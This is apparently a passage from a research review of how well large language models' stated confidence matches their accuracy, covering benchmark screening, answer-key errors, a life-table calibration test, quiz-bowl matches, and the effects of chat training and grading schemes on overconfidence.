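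But the questions are also very difficult, and usually require graduate-level expertise or highly specialised knowledge. New models might fail such questions and be overconfident even without the screening, as the hard-easy effect would predict. HLE alone cannot separate these explanations because it has no comparison set of unscreened questions by the same contributors. Phan and colleagues logged the attempts, so a random sample of all the questions that contributors tried, including those that models solved, could serve as the comparison set. If a new model were well calibrated on that sample and badly calibrated on HLE, the screening would be the cause.

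Screening with models from 2024 explains less of a model's overconfidence if the model now answers more than half of the questions correctly, since it no longer shares most of the older models' mistakes, though many of its remaining mistakes may still be the same as theirs. The published questions have also been available to developers since early 2025. A model that had learned some of the answers would be right and confident on those questions, which would improve its accuracy and calibration scores without making it better at judging unfamiliar questions.

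Models also can't score on a question without answering it. This grading rewards guessing, which may affect how they express confidence.

### Wrong answer keys

Screening also selects for faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that finds the right one is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong answer keys and no model gave the same wrong answers. All 2,100 would pass, and they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed, about five times their original share.

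Expert review could remove some of these, but reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. After several rounds of checks, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. The research organisation FutureHouse had argued in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong. When Phan and colleagues had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, they found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert counted as disagreement.

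Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One official answer traced a palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements to the reticular formation instead of the midbrain. Some corrections affected only the written solution, which isn't used in grading, so the table covers only text questions where they changed the question or the answer. It averages results over five attempts.

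| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 70% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 83% | 47% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by 30 points and calibration error fell by 29. The two changes were also close in size for the other models. Lower confidence does not explain the improvement, since on questions with faulty wording the models' mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair. Much of the apparent overconfidence on these questions arose because correct answers had been marked wrong.

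The rise in confidence also shows that models were somewhat less sure when a question was ambiguous or incomplete, whereas Koriat's students could not tell misleading questions from ordinary ones. A wrong answer key cannot lower confidence in this way, because the person or model answering never sees the key.

Faulty questions explain much less of the overconfidence on HLE as a whole. Across all the text questions, the corrections lowered calibration error by 7 to 10 points, to between 32% and 63% for the seven models compared. Accuracy rose about a quarter as much on the full set as on the corrected subset, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text questions were changed in ways that could affect grading.

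The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and used the results to flag suspicious answer keys. Models also suggested repairs, but human experts made the final decisions. This process is better at finding keys that wrongly count against models than keys that wrongly favour them. The original screening should have left few of the second kind, but the experts may sometimes have accepted a plausible but wrong answer from a model.

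### Conjectures that a model expected to solve

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to include only conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known, which ruled out the most famous problems. This method needed no answer key and did not select questions because models had failed them.

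On August 12, 2026, the model estimated its probability of solving each conjecture. It then worked on them until September 1 with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. A separate copy checked each solution, and the researchers had the proofs verified with the proof checker Lean.

Eight of the 100 problems turned out to have been solved before the forecasts, two of them by the model while it was preparing the list. Five others had faulty statements. For two of these, the model exploited a missing condition to correctly answer the question as written, but this did not settle the conjecture the mathematicians had intended. The main analysis covers the other 87.

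The model solved nine of the conjectures. That is impressive for unsolved research problems, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean probability | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |
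| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% |

The model's overconfidence score and ECE were both 0.51, and its Brier score was 0.351. A forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 10.3%, the share the model solved, would have scored 0.093. The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts were of some use for deciding which problems to try first. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

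Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a promising reduction as if it were a proof. It gave an 85% chance to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, and reduced it to two explicit conditions on the signs of certain quantities, but could not prove that the conditions hold. The attempt at the problem with a 90% forecast also ended with unproven inequalities.

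The model made these forecasts before attempting the conjectures, whereas HLE measures confidence in a finished answer. It greatly overestimated its chances, but after the work and the checks it claimed only partial progress on the 75 conjectures that remained open.

### Why selecting on confidence is different

Someone who selects questions by looking only at a judge's confidence cannot make a perfectly calibrated judge overconfident. From the thousand answers in the earlier example, keep those with at least 90% confidence. That leaves 900 answers, of which 855 are correct, and both confidence and accuracy are 95%. In general, for any set S of confidence levels,

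mean accuracy when confidence is in S = mean confidence when confidence is in S

Selecting questions by failure breaks this equality because it uses the outcomes, whereas selecting by confidence uses only what the judge had already stated. A calibrated forecaster asked for conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of solving would have solved at least half of them, apart from luck. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was not calibrated at these levels of confidence, and the choice of problems does not explain the miscalibration.

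The model could overestimate its chances on the selected conjectures without overestimating its chances on conjectures in general. Suppose a forecaster has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 conjectures and a 10% chance of solving each of 900 others. It judges the 100 correctly. Of the 900, it mistakenly gives 90 a probability of 60% and the other 810 a probability of 4.4%, so its average forecast for the 900 is still right. When asked for conjectures it has at least a 50% chance of solving, it selects 190. It expects to solve 60% of them and solves about 36%, although its forecasts for all 1,000 are correct on average.

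This is regression to the mean again. Such a forecaster is badly calibrated because of noise, not optimism, and it is underconfident about the problems it leaves off the list. The experiment recorded no forecasts below 50%, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was underconfident elsewhere. Asking the model for forecasts on a random sample of open conjectures would settle this.

The conjectures had also been selected on failure in another way, because people had worked on them without solving them, and easy problems tend not to stay open. An argument that looks likely to work on a textbook exercise usually does, because textbook exercises have known solutions. An equally promising argument is much less likely to work on a conjecture that has survived serious attempts, because someone has often tried it already.

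HLE gives a model no indication of how its questions were chosen, but GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had searched specifically for open problems and could have allowed for their history. It did not, and a possible explanation from PMM theory is that the model learned how reliable promising arguments are from a reference class of solved problems, then applied those cue validities to unsolved ones. The theory also suggests a further test, asking the model how many of the 100 conjectures it would solve. People's estimates of their total score on a difficult quiz are much more accurate than their confidence in single answers, so the model's estimate might be well below 62.

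### How far one list of conjectures can be trusted

The researchers' exclusion of 13 problems cannot explain overconfidence this large. Even if all 13 counted as successes, the model would have solved 22 of 100 problems, against a mean forecast of 62.4%.

Luck cannot explain the gap either, though the problems are not independent. One argument solved two of the nine conjectures and another solved three, so the successes amount to about six separate discoveries. Khaitan and colleagues calculated that, if the problems were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁴ of doing so badly. A more cautious estimate treats the list as only 60 independent problems. Chance would then rarely move the success rate by more than 13 points, far less than the 51-point gap.

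Neither calculation allows for an error that affects every forecast at once. All the forecasts concern one model in one field during one three-week campaign. If the model overestimated its general ability in geometric analysis, all 87 forecasts would be too high, and it might do better in a field it knows well. The forecasts also referred to one or two focused sessions, but the actual effort may have been quite different. Khaitan and colleagues do not specify how much work went into each problem.

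Uneven effort matters more for the ranking. If the model worked longest on the conjectures it favoured, it would have solved more of those even if its forecasts contained no information about difficulty. Resampling whole groups of related problems, from a slightly larger set of 92, gave a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Eight of the nine successes were among the lesser-known conjectures, where the AUROC was 0.73. The model solved only one of the better-known conjectures, and had given it a forecast of 50%, the lowest possible.

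## LifeEval: language models when only difficulty changes

Humanity's Last Exam cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of screening. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a set of questions that vary in difficulty and almost nothing else. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

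Nobody knows when a particular person will die, but life tables give the chance of dying at each age. The researchers used these tables to calculate how likely each guess was to be right.

### One question worked through

The paper's example concerns an American man who has lived to at least 25, with a range of 5 years. In the sample answer, the model guesses 78 and gives a confidence of 35%. The guess counts as right if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83. For a guess k and a range of r years, the probability of this is

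p = Σ S(i) × q(i), for i from k − r to k + r

where S(i) is the chance that someone of this sex and current age lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers took q from the US Social Security Administration's table for 2022.

The sum equals the share of people who reach the start of the range minus the share who outlive its end. Suppose, in round numbers, that of 1,000 men alive at 25, 660 reach 73 and 380 reach 84. Then 280 die at ages 73 to 83, so the true probability is 28% and the model is overconfident by 7 points.

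A question's difficulty is the chance that the best possible guess is wrong. If a guess of 82 would be right 31% of the time and no other guess would do better, the highest achievable score is 31% and the difficulty is 69%. With a range of one year on either side, a guess covers only three ages, so even the best guess is usually wrong. For a man who is 80, a range of 20 years covers almost every possibility. The highest achievable score averages 56.8% across all the questions.

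### What the design removes

LifeEval avoids item selection by varying age, sex and range without regard to which questions models got wrong. The difficulty is also visible in the question, which specifies whether the guess must be within one year or twenty.

The design also removes luck from measured accuracy. Each guess is scored using a probability from a table, not the outcome of one death, so linear dependency disappears. A judge who always stated the true probability would show no hard-easy effect, whereas Merkle's proof implies that the same judge would usually show one on an ordinary quiz.

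Scale-end effects and rounding remain, but both are small. If a model's reports varied around the true probability with a standard deviation of 14 points, as people's did in the data of Juslin and his co-authors, the floor at 0% would add about 2 points to average confidence where the true probability is 10%, and the ceiling at 100% would subtract 2 or 3 points where it is 92%. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers and reasoning models in 61.1%, but rounding to the nearest 5% changes a number by at most 2.5 points.

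The table is an imperfect standard because it applies the death rates of a single year to a whole lifetime, whereas a man who is 25 today will face the death rates of later decades. The true probabilities may therefore differ somewhat from the table's, but this cannot explain why the models' confidence hardly changes with the range.

LifeEval involves no clear distribution shift either. All the questions have the same form, and nothing suggests that a question about one year is further from a model's training data than a question about twenty years. If models are overconfident on the narrow ranges, then difficulty alone can cause overconfidence.

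### Confidence moves too little

The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On the hardest questions, which had a range of one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%, so the models were overconfident by about 25 points. On the easiest, which had a range of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. Rounding and the limits of the confidence scale could account for only a few points of these gaps.

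For each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 if confidence stays the same at every difficulty. It averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for the six chat models. If the highest achievable score drops by 50 points, confidence falls by about 42 points at a slope of 0.17 and by about 14 points at a slope of 0.73.

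| Model | Type | Actual probability | Mean confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
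| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

Ten of the 11 models were almost equally good at guessing when people die, scoring within 4 points of the highest achievable score, but their mean confidence ranged from 50% to 80%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is grouped with the chat models but had a slope typical of the reasoning models. Without it, the chat models' average slope would be 0.84.

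The closest human comparison is the slope of 0.42 that Juslin and his co-authors found after correcting for linear dependency but not for scale-end effects. Judged against that slope, the reasoning models were more sensitive to difficulty than people, and most of the chat models were less sensitive. The comparison is rough because the people answered general-knowledge questions with two options and rated their confidence on a scale that started at 50%.

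### Memory, noise or neglect of the range

Life tables are public, so some models may have memorized them. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning in all 8,261 responses for signs of memorization. It found strong evidence in 22% of them, and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Under PMM theory, a judge who remembers the table should be well calibrated. A low slope would then come from remembering that one table and might not carry over to other subjects. The best evidence against this explanation is that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed no sign of using the table in 692 of 751 responses, and its slope on those was still 0.18. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had fewer than 50 such responses, too few to tell whether memory explains their slopes.

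The researchers argue that noise causes the hard-easy effect, because confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does. This explanation fits many human studies better than it fits LifeEval. In LifeEval the question itself fixes the difficulty, so the effect can't come from lucky scores regressing to the mean. Random errors around the true probability would also leave average confidence unchanged except near the ends of the scale. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 1.00, was about as confident of coming within one year as within twenty, so it neglected a number printed in the question. Griffin and Tversky described a similar neglect in people.

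PMM theory deals with choices between two answers, so it applies only loosely here. Extended naturally to this task, it predicts that a judge familiar with ages at death should be well calibrated at every range. The models with the lowest slopes come close to this. The others are miscalibrated even though nobody selected the questions, and the item-selection account does not predict this.

### Ordinary test questions

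Michael and colleagues also gave the models five existing question sets. The table shows averages over the 11 models, calculated from the paper's results. In HaluEval, the models judged supplied answers rather than answering questions themselves. About half of those answers were deliberately false, so "correct" is the share of supplied answers that were true.

| Questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
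|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, supplied answers | 52% | 69% | 17 points |
| LSAT, logic puzzles from the law school test | 59% | 84% | 25 points |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| SAT, questions on reading passages | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| SciQ, science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |

The models were again overconfident on the harder sets and underconfident on the easier ones, but difficulty was not the only factor. Their accuracy was nearly the same on the SAT and SciQ questions, yet their underconfidence differed by 7 points. They were overconfident on BoolQ even though they got 82% right, which suggests a real bias under the test proposed by Juslin and his colleagues.

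On the logic puzzles, four models got about 96% right on average and were 94% confident. The other seven got 37% right and were 78% confident. Both groups answered the same questions, yet they differed by 59 points in accuracy and only 16 points in confidence.

None of these five sets is a random sample from a defined environment. The researchers also kept only questions to which all 11 models gave usable answers, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They did not correct these results for linear dependency. Skipping the correction matters little for sets of a thousand questions or more, where chance shifts accuracy by about a percentage point, but it could matter for the 86 puzzles.

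### Asking before the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared language models directly with people in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. When the models gave an answer and a confidence level together, they were right on 29% to 69% of the expert questions, depending on the model and subject. If the models were overconfident throughout, their calibration errors imply a mean confidence between 81% and 89% on those questions.

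The models responded less to difficulty than the people in Moore and Healy's 2008 experiments, whose quizzes also came in sets of ten. However, the models answered different questions because the originals were not available. The people had also estimated their total scores, a judgment that PMM theory distinguishes from confidence in single answers.

Xu and colleagues then asked for confidence before the answer. The model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, and it answered them in a separate prompt. For comparison, they also had models estimate their score after answering ten questions. The table gives the ECE for one hard subject and one easy one.

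| Questions and model | Confidence with each answer | Score estimated after answering | Score estimated without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chemistry, GPT-4o | 48.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| Expert chemistry, Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 52.8% | 21.7% |
| Expert chemistry, Llama 3 70B | 50.7% | 47.2% | 22.2% |
| College biology, GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| College biology, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2% | 7.9% | 17.1% |
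| College biology, Llama 3 70B | 1.4% | 5.0% | 17.1% |

On the hard questions, only GPT-4o was much better calibrated when it estimated its score after answering, and its estimates were still far off. People show a similar improvement on an ordinary quiz. Estimating without answering improved calibration on the hard questions for all three models. But it lowered Claude's and Llama's confidence on easy and hard questions alike, much as a higher temperature does for an image classifier, and left both models underconfident in biology. Only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

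On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's mean confidence was 87% when it gave its answer and confidence together and 25% when it gave them separately. Its accuracy was 31% and 36%, respectively. The researchers suggest that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so it defaults to a typical confidence, but they did not test this. Models told to play an expert also gave higher confidence estimates than models told to play a layman, although their accuracy was about the same.

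These results involve some selection because specialists wrote the expert questions to be hard. The researchers did not correct for linear dependency, but with a hundred or more questions in most subjects, it could flatten the relation between confidence and accuracy only slightly.

### Against quiz teams

In *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), difficulty changes within each question. Each of the 243 questions has at least five sentences of clues, ordered from obscure to easy, and a player can interrupt at any point to answer. A player who interrupts with a wrong answer loses points, so players should interrupt only when they are confident enough. Seventeen teams of experienced quiz players competed against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small open model.

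The two GPT models buzzed with wrong answers considerably more often than the human teams. Lower accuracy does not fully explain this, because three-quarters of the human players were less accurate than the best models for most of a question, yet human teams generally had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes. In a separate test with 15 players, people buzzed more than half the time when they had the right answer in mind, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. The models therefore buzzed too often with wrong answers and too rarely with right ones, which is poor ranking as well as poor calibration.

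But the comparison is unfair to the models, because the questions were strongly selected to make models fail. The writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked and had to revise each question until the model failed at every sentence before the last two. Sung and colleagues encouraged clues that drew a confident wrong guess, and editors checked that people could answer by the end. One question describes how the novelist Alice Walker travelled to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 wrongly answered "Zora Neale Hurston". The town is a good cue to Hurston in most texts, but in this question it leads to the wrong answer.

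The researchers had also used older questions, which nobody had written to fool a model, to set each model's threshold for buzzing. A threshold that works in one reference class will be too low in another where answers given with the same confidence are right less often. The human players could raise theirs after a few bad buzzes, but the models' thresholds were fixed before the matches.

### Newer models on hard and unknowable questions

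The hard-easy pattern persists in newer models. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 38 tasks divided into standard and hard. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The study rescaled these ratings to 0–1 and subtracted accuracy.

The gap was larger on the hard tasks for all 12 models, and its average rose from 20 points to 42. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet it rose from −3 to 20, and for Gemini 3.0 Flash from 10 to 34. The rise is more informative than the level, because a rating of 8 out of 10 is not a stated probability of 80%. Selection may have contributed to the rise, since the hard tasks include Humanity's Last Exam and other benchmarks built to challenge leading models. Linear dependency did not contribute, because the researchers sorted the tasks in advance rather than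 by the scores they measured.

The models also rated how much effort each task had taken. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues reversed this rating and treated it as a forecast of success, the average gap was close to zero on standard tasks and 13 points on hard ones. For most models, the effort ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, especially on tasks that require reasoning. The effort ratings therefore contained information about difficulty that the confidence ratings did not fully reflect.

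Hard questions do not always produce overconfidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. One question of the last kind asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Most models gave about 25% confidence on these unknowable questions, which is the chance level with four options, but they were right more often than that, so they were underconfident.

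PMM theory predicts the 25% for a judge with no usable cue. The models' better-than-chance results suggest that the answer options contained weak cues that improved the models' answers without raising their confidence. The wording of an unknowable question also shows how hard it is, whereas a question about the fifth word of a chapter resembles many that a model can answer. Some weaker models were severely overconfident about book wording.

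The best models matched the one human tester:

| | Correct | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6% |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4% |

Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The human result comes from only one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. One researcher wrote all the questions to expose particular weaknesses, so they are a selected sample, but he did not filter them by whether models failed.

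### The same questions with the evidence buried

A question can also become harder without any change in its wording. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models in September 2026 on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. In the clean condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the buried condition, it also held all the other documents, so the model had to search. Each model tried every question three times in each condition. The table is calculated from the published confidence bins and leaves out 14 wrong answers given without a confidence level.

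| Model | Confidence, clean | Correct, clean | Confidence, buried | Correct, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.4% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 85.2% | 93.8% | 72.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.6% | 82.9% | 94.5% | 74.0% |

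Overconfidence rose by 3 to 8 points for all six models. On average, accuracy fell by 9 points and confidence by less than 4. Human confidence falls at a similar rate relative to accuracy on representative samples.

The levels of overconfidence are less certain than the rise. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, for example when a model wrote "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and two of the 41 questions were faulty. These errors make models look overconfident in both conditions, so comparing the conditions largely cancels them out. Selection effects also cancel out, because both conditions use the same questions. Sánchez did not correct for linear dependency, but he fixed the two conditions in advance, so chance variation in measured accuracy would not systematically produce a rise.

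Luck could still account for some of the individual differences. Without the two faulty questions, the fall in accuracy was clearly greater than zero only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agreement among all six models is stronger evidence than any single model's result. It is weaker evidence than six independent experiments would provide, because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

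## Same questions, different confidence: chat training and the way of asking

If the questions and the information needed to answer them stay the same, neither selection nor difficulty can explain a change in a model's confidence. Researchers can keep both the same by testing a model before and after a stage of training, or by asking for its confidence in two ways.

### Before and after chat training

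A language model's developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, usually by combining supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example conversations, with training that favours responses people prefer.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measures confidence by the token probability of each answer letter. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model was much less well calibrated. Loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams.

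*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models should be at least weakly calibrated. Pretraining minimises the negative log-likelihood of real text. If a model gives too much total probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly and the rest up would lower this loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Temperature scaling also adjusts probabilities to lower the negative log-likelihood. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so nothing in it preserves this calibration.

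If this is right, calibration should get worse in the training stages that stop using a loss of this kind. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three models from one lineage. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, which also minimises the negative log-likelihood, were better calibrated than a version trained further to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) is consistent with this. It reports that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it harmed it in models that handle both images and text. LLaVA, one of the model families in that study, had only supervised fine-tuning.

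Chat models also receive questions in a format that uses markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this format from that of training. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and used token probabilities to measure confidence. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

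| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2% |
| Chat model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3% |
| Chat model, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0% |

Training accounts for 13.1 points of the rise in ECE and the format for 2.7. Accuracy rose slightly at both steps, so the chat models were worse calibrated on questions that had become easier for them. The size of the effect varied widely. ECE rose from 4.0% to 13.7% for the larger Qwen3 model and from 6.2% to 42.1% for the smaller Gemma 3 model. That Gemma model was right 58.1% of the time, so it must have given nearly 100% to almost every answer it chose. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but values this high fit only the confidence in the chosen answer.)

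### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then gave the model a question with one of its four options presented as the answer, and asked how confident it was in that answer. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options and measured confidence in three ways: the token probability of "true", a stated percentage, and a rating from "very low" to "very high".

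| Measure | Extra confidence in an "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Words | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The effect is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, which would raise confidence in the user's answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. Llama 3.1 70B hardly showed it in its stated percentages, where the gap was 1.5 points. The prompts' wording also differed slightly, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

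Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as a sign that it had good reason to. In ordinary use, this would be a valid cue. The chat models chose the right option about 73% of the time, so an answer they had chosen was much more likely to be right than an option picked at random. In the experiment, however, the researchers put every option into the model's turn, and only one in four was right, so the cue was no longer valid, just as colour was no longer a valid cue in the reversed digits.

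This also limits what we can learn from the experiment about the proposed remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. When three-quarters of the answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. The other tests are more relevant because they used mathematics problems and open-ended questions, which had no list of options to insert, and the paper describes the answers as self-generated. In those tests, confidence in "own" answers was 8 to 20 points higher on average, and calibration was again worse.

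### Other ways of asking

Letting a model reason before it answers can raise its confidence as well. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that seven models gave their chosen option a higher token probability when they wrote out their reasoning first, and that the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. This is probably because the reasoning usually ends in a conclusion, which makes the final letter easy to predict. The token probability then mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, so it can be high even when the reasoning is wrong.

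Stated confidence has a different weakness, because it can stay high even when the answer is wrong. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested models on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. The models' median stated confidence ranged from 90% to 100%, and it stayed above 80% whether the answers were right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high, but they varied more and were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones, so they provided information about errors that stated confidence did not.

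In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked six models the same factual questions with and without a list of four possible answers. GPT-4o's ECE was 45.0% without the list and 3.7% with it. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o judged what it knew any better, because the list also made the questions easier. Average accuracy across the six models rose from 13% to 53%. If the models were overconfident throughout, their ECEs imply that mean confidence only fell from about 84% without the list to 80% with it, so calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose.

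Stated confidence differs from model to model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify which answer a teenager had written, and their average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%. Confidence varied far more with which model was answering than with whether the answer was right. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right (correlation 0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. One unusual task cannot show how these models behave elsewhere, but LifeEval also found large differences in confidence between models that were about equally accurate.

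### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from writing "I don't know", so guessing is always at least as good. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little. Developers who train or select models to do well on such tests will favour models that guess.

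Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would expect to lose a point by answering, so it should say "I don't know". Researchers could then check whether its accuracy and error rate change as they should when the threshold changes, without asking for a probability at all.

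Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it does not fully explain overconfidence, since a model could guess and still give its guess 10% confidence. Right-or-wrong grading neither rewards nor penalises stating that low confidence, so something else must push confidence up. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Leng and others that reward models, which score a chat model's responses during training, often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues also offer no experiment in which changing the grading during training changed a model's behaviour.

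They criticise the use of calibration error as a measure of hallucination, their word for plausible falsehoods. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, although it hallucinates every time. A model that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has a calibration error of 100%. Both examples are sound, but they show only that calibration error is a poor measure of false statements. It still measures how far confidence can be trusted, if researchers also report accuracy and say whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

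### Do models estimate their scores differently?

PMM theory's most distinctive prediction is the confidence-frequency effect, in which people's average confidence in single answers exceeds their estimate of the share they got right. If training had set one general level of confidence in a model, its average confidence and its estimated share of correct answers would be about the same.

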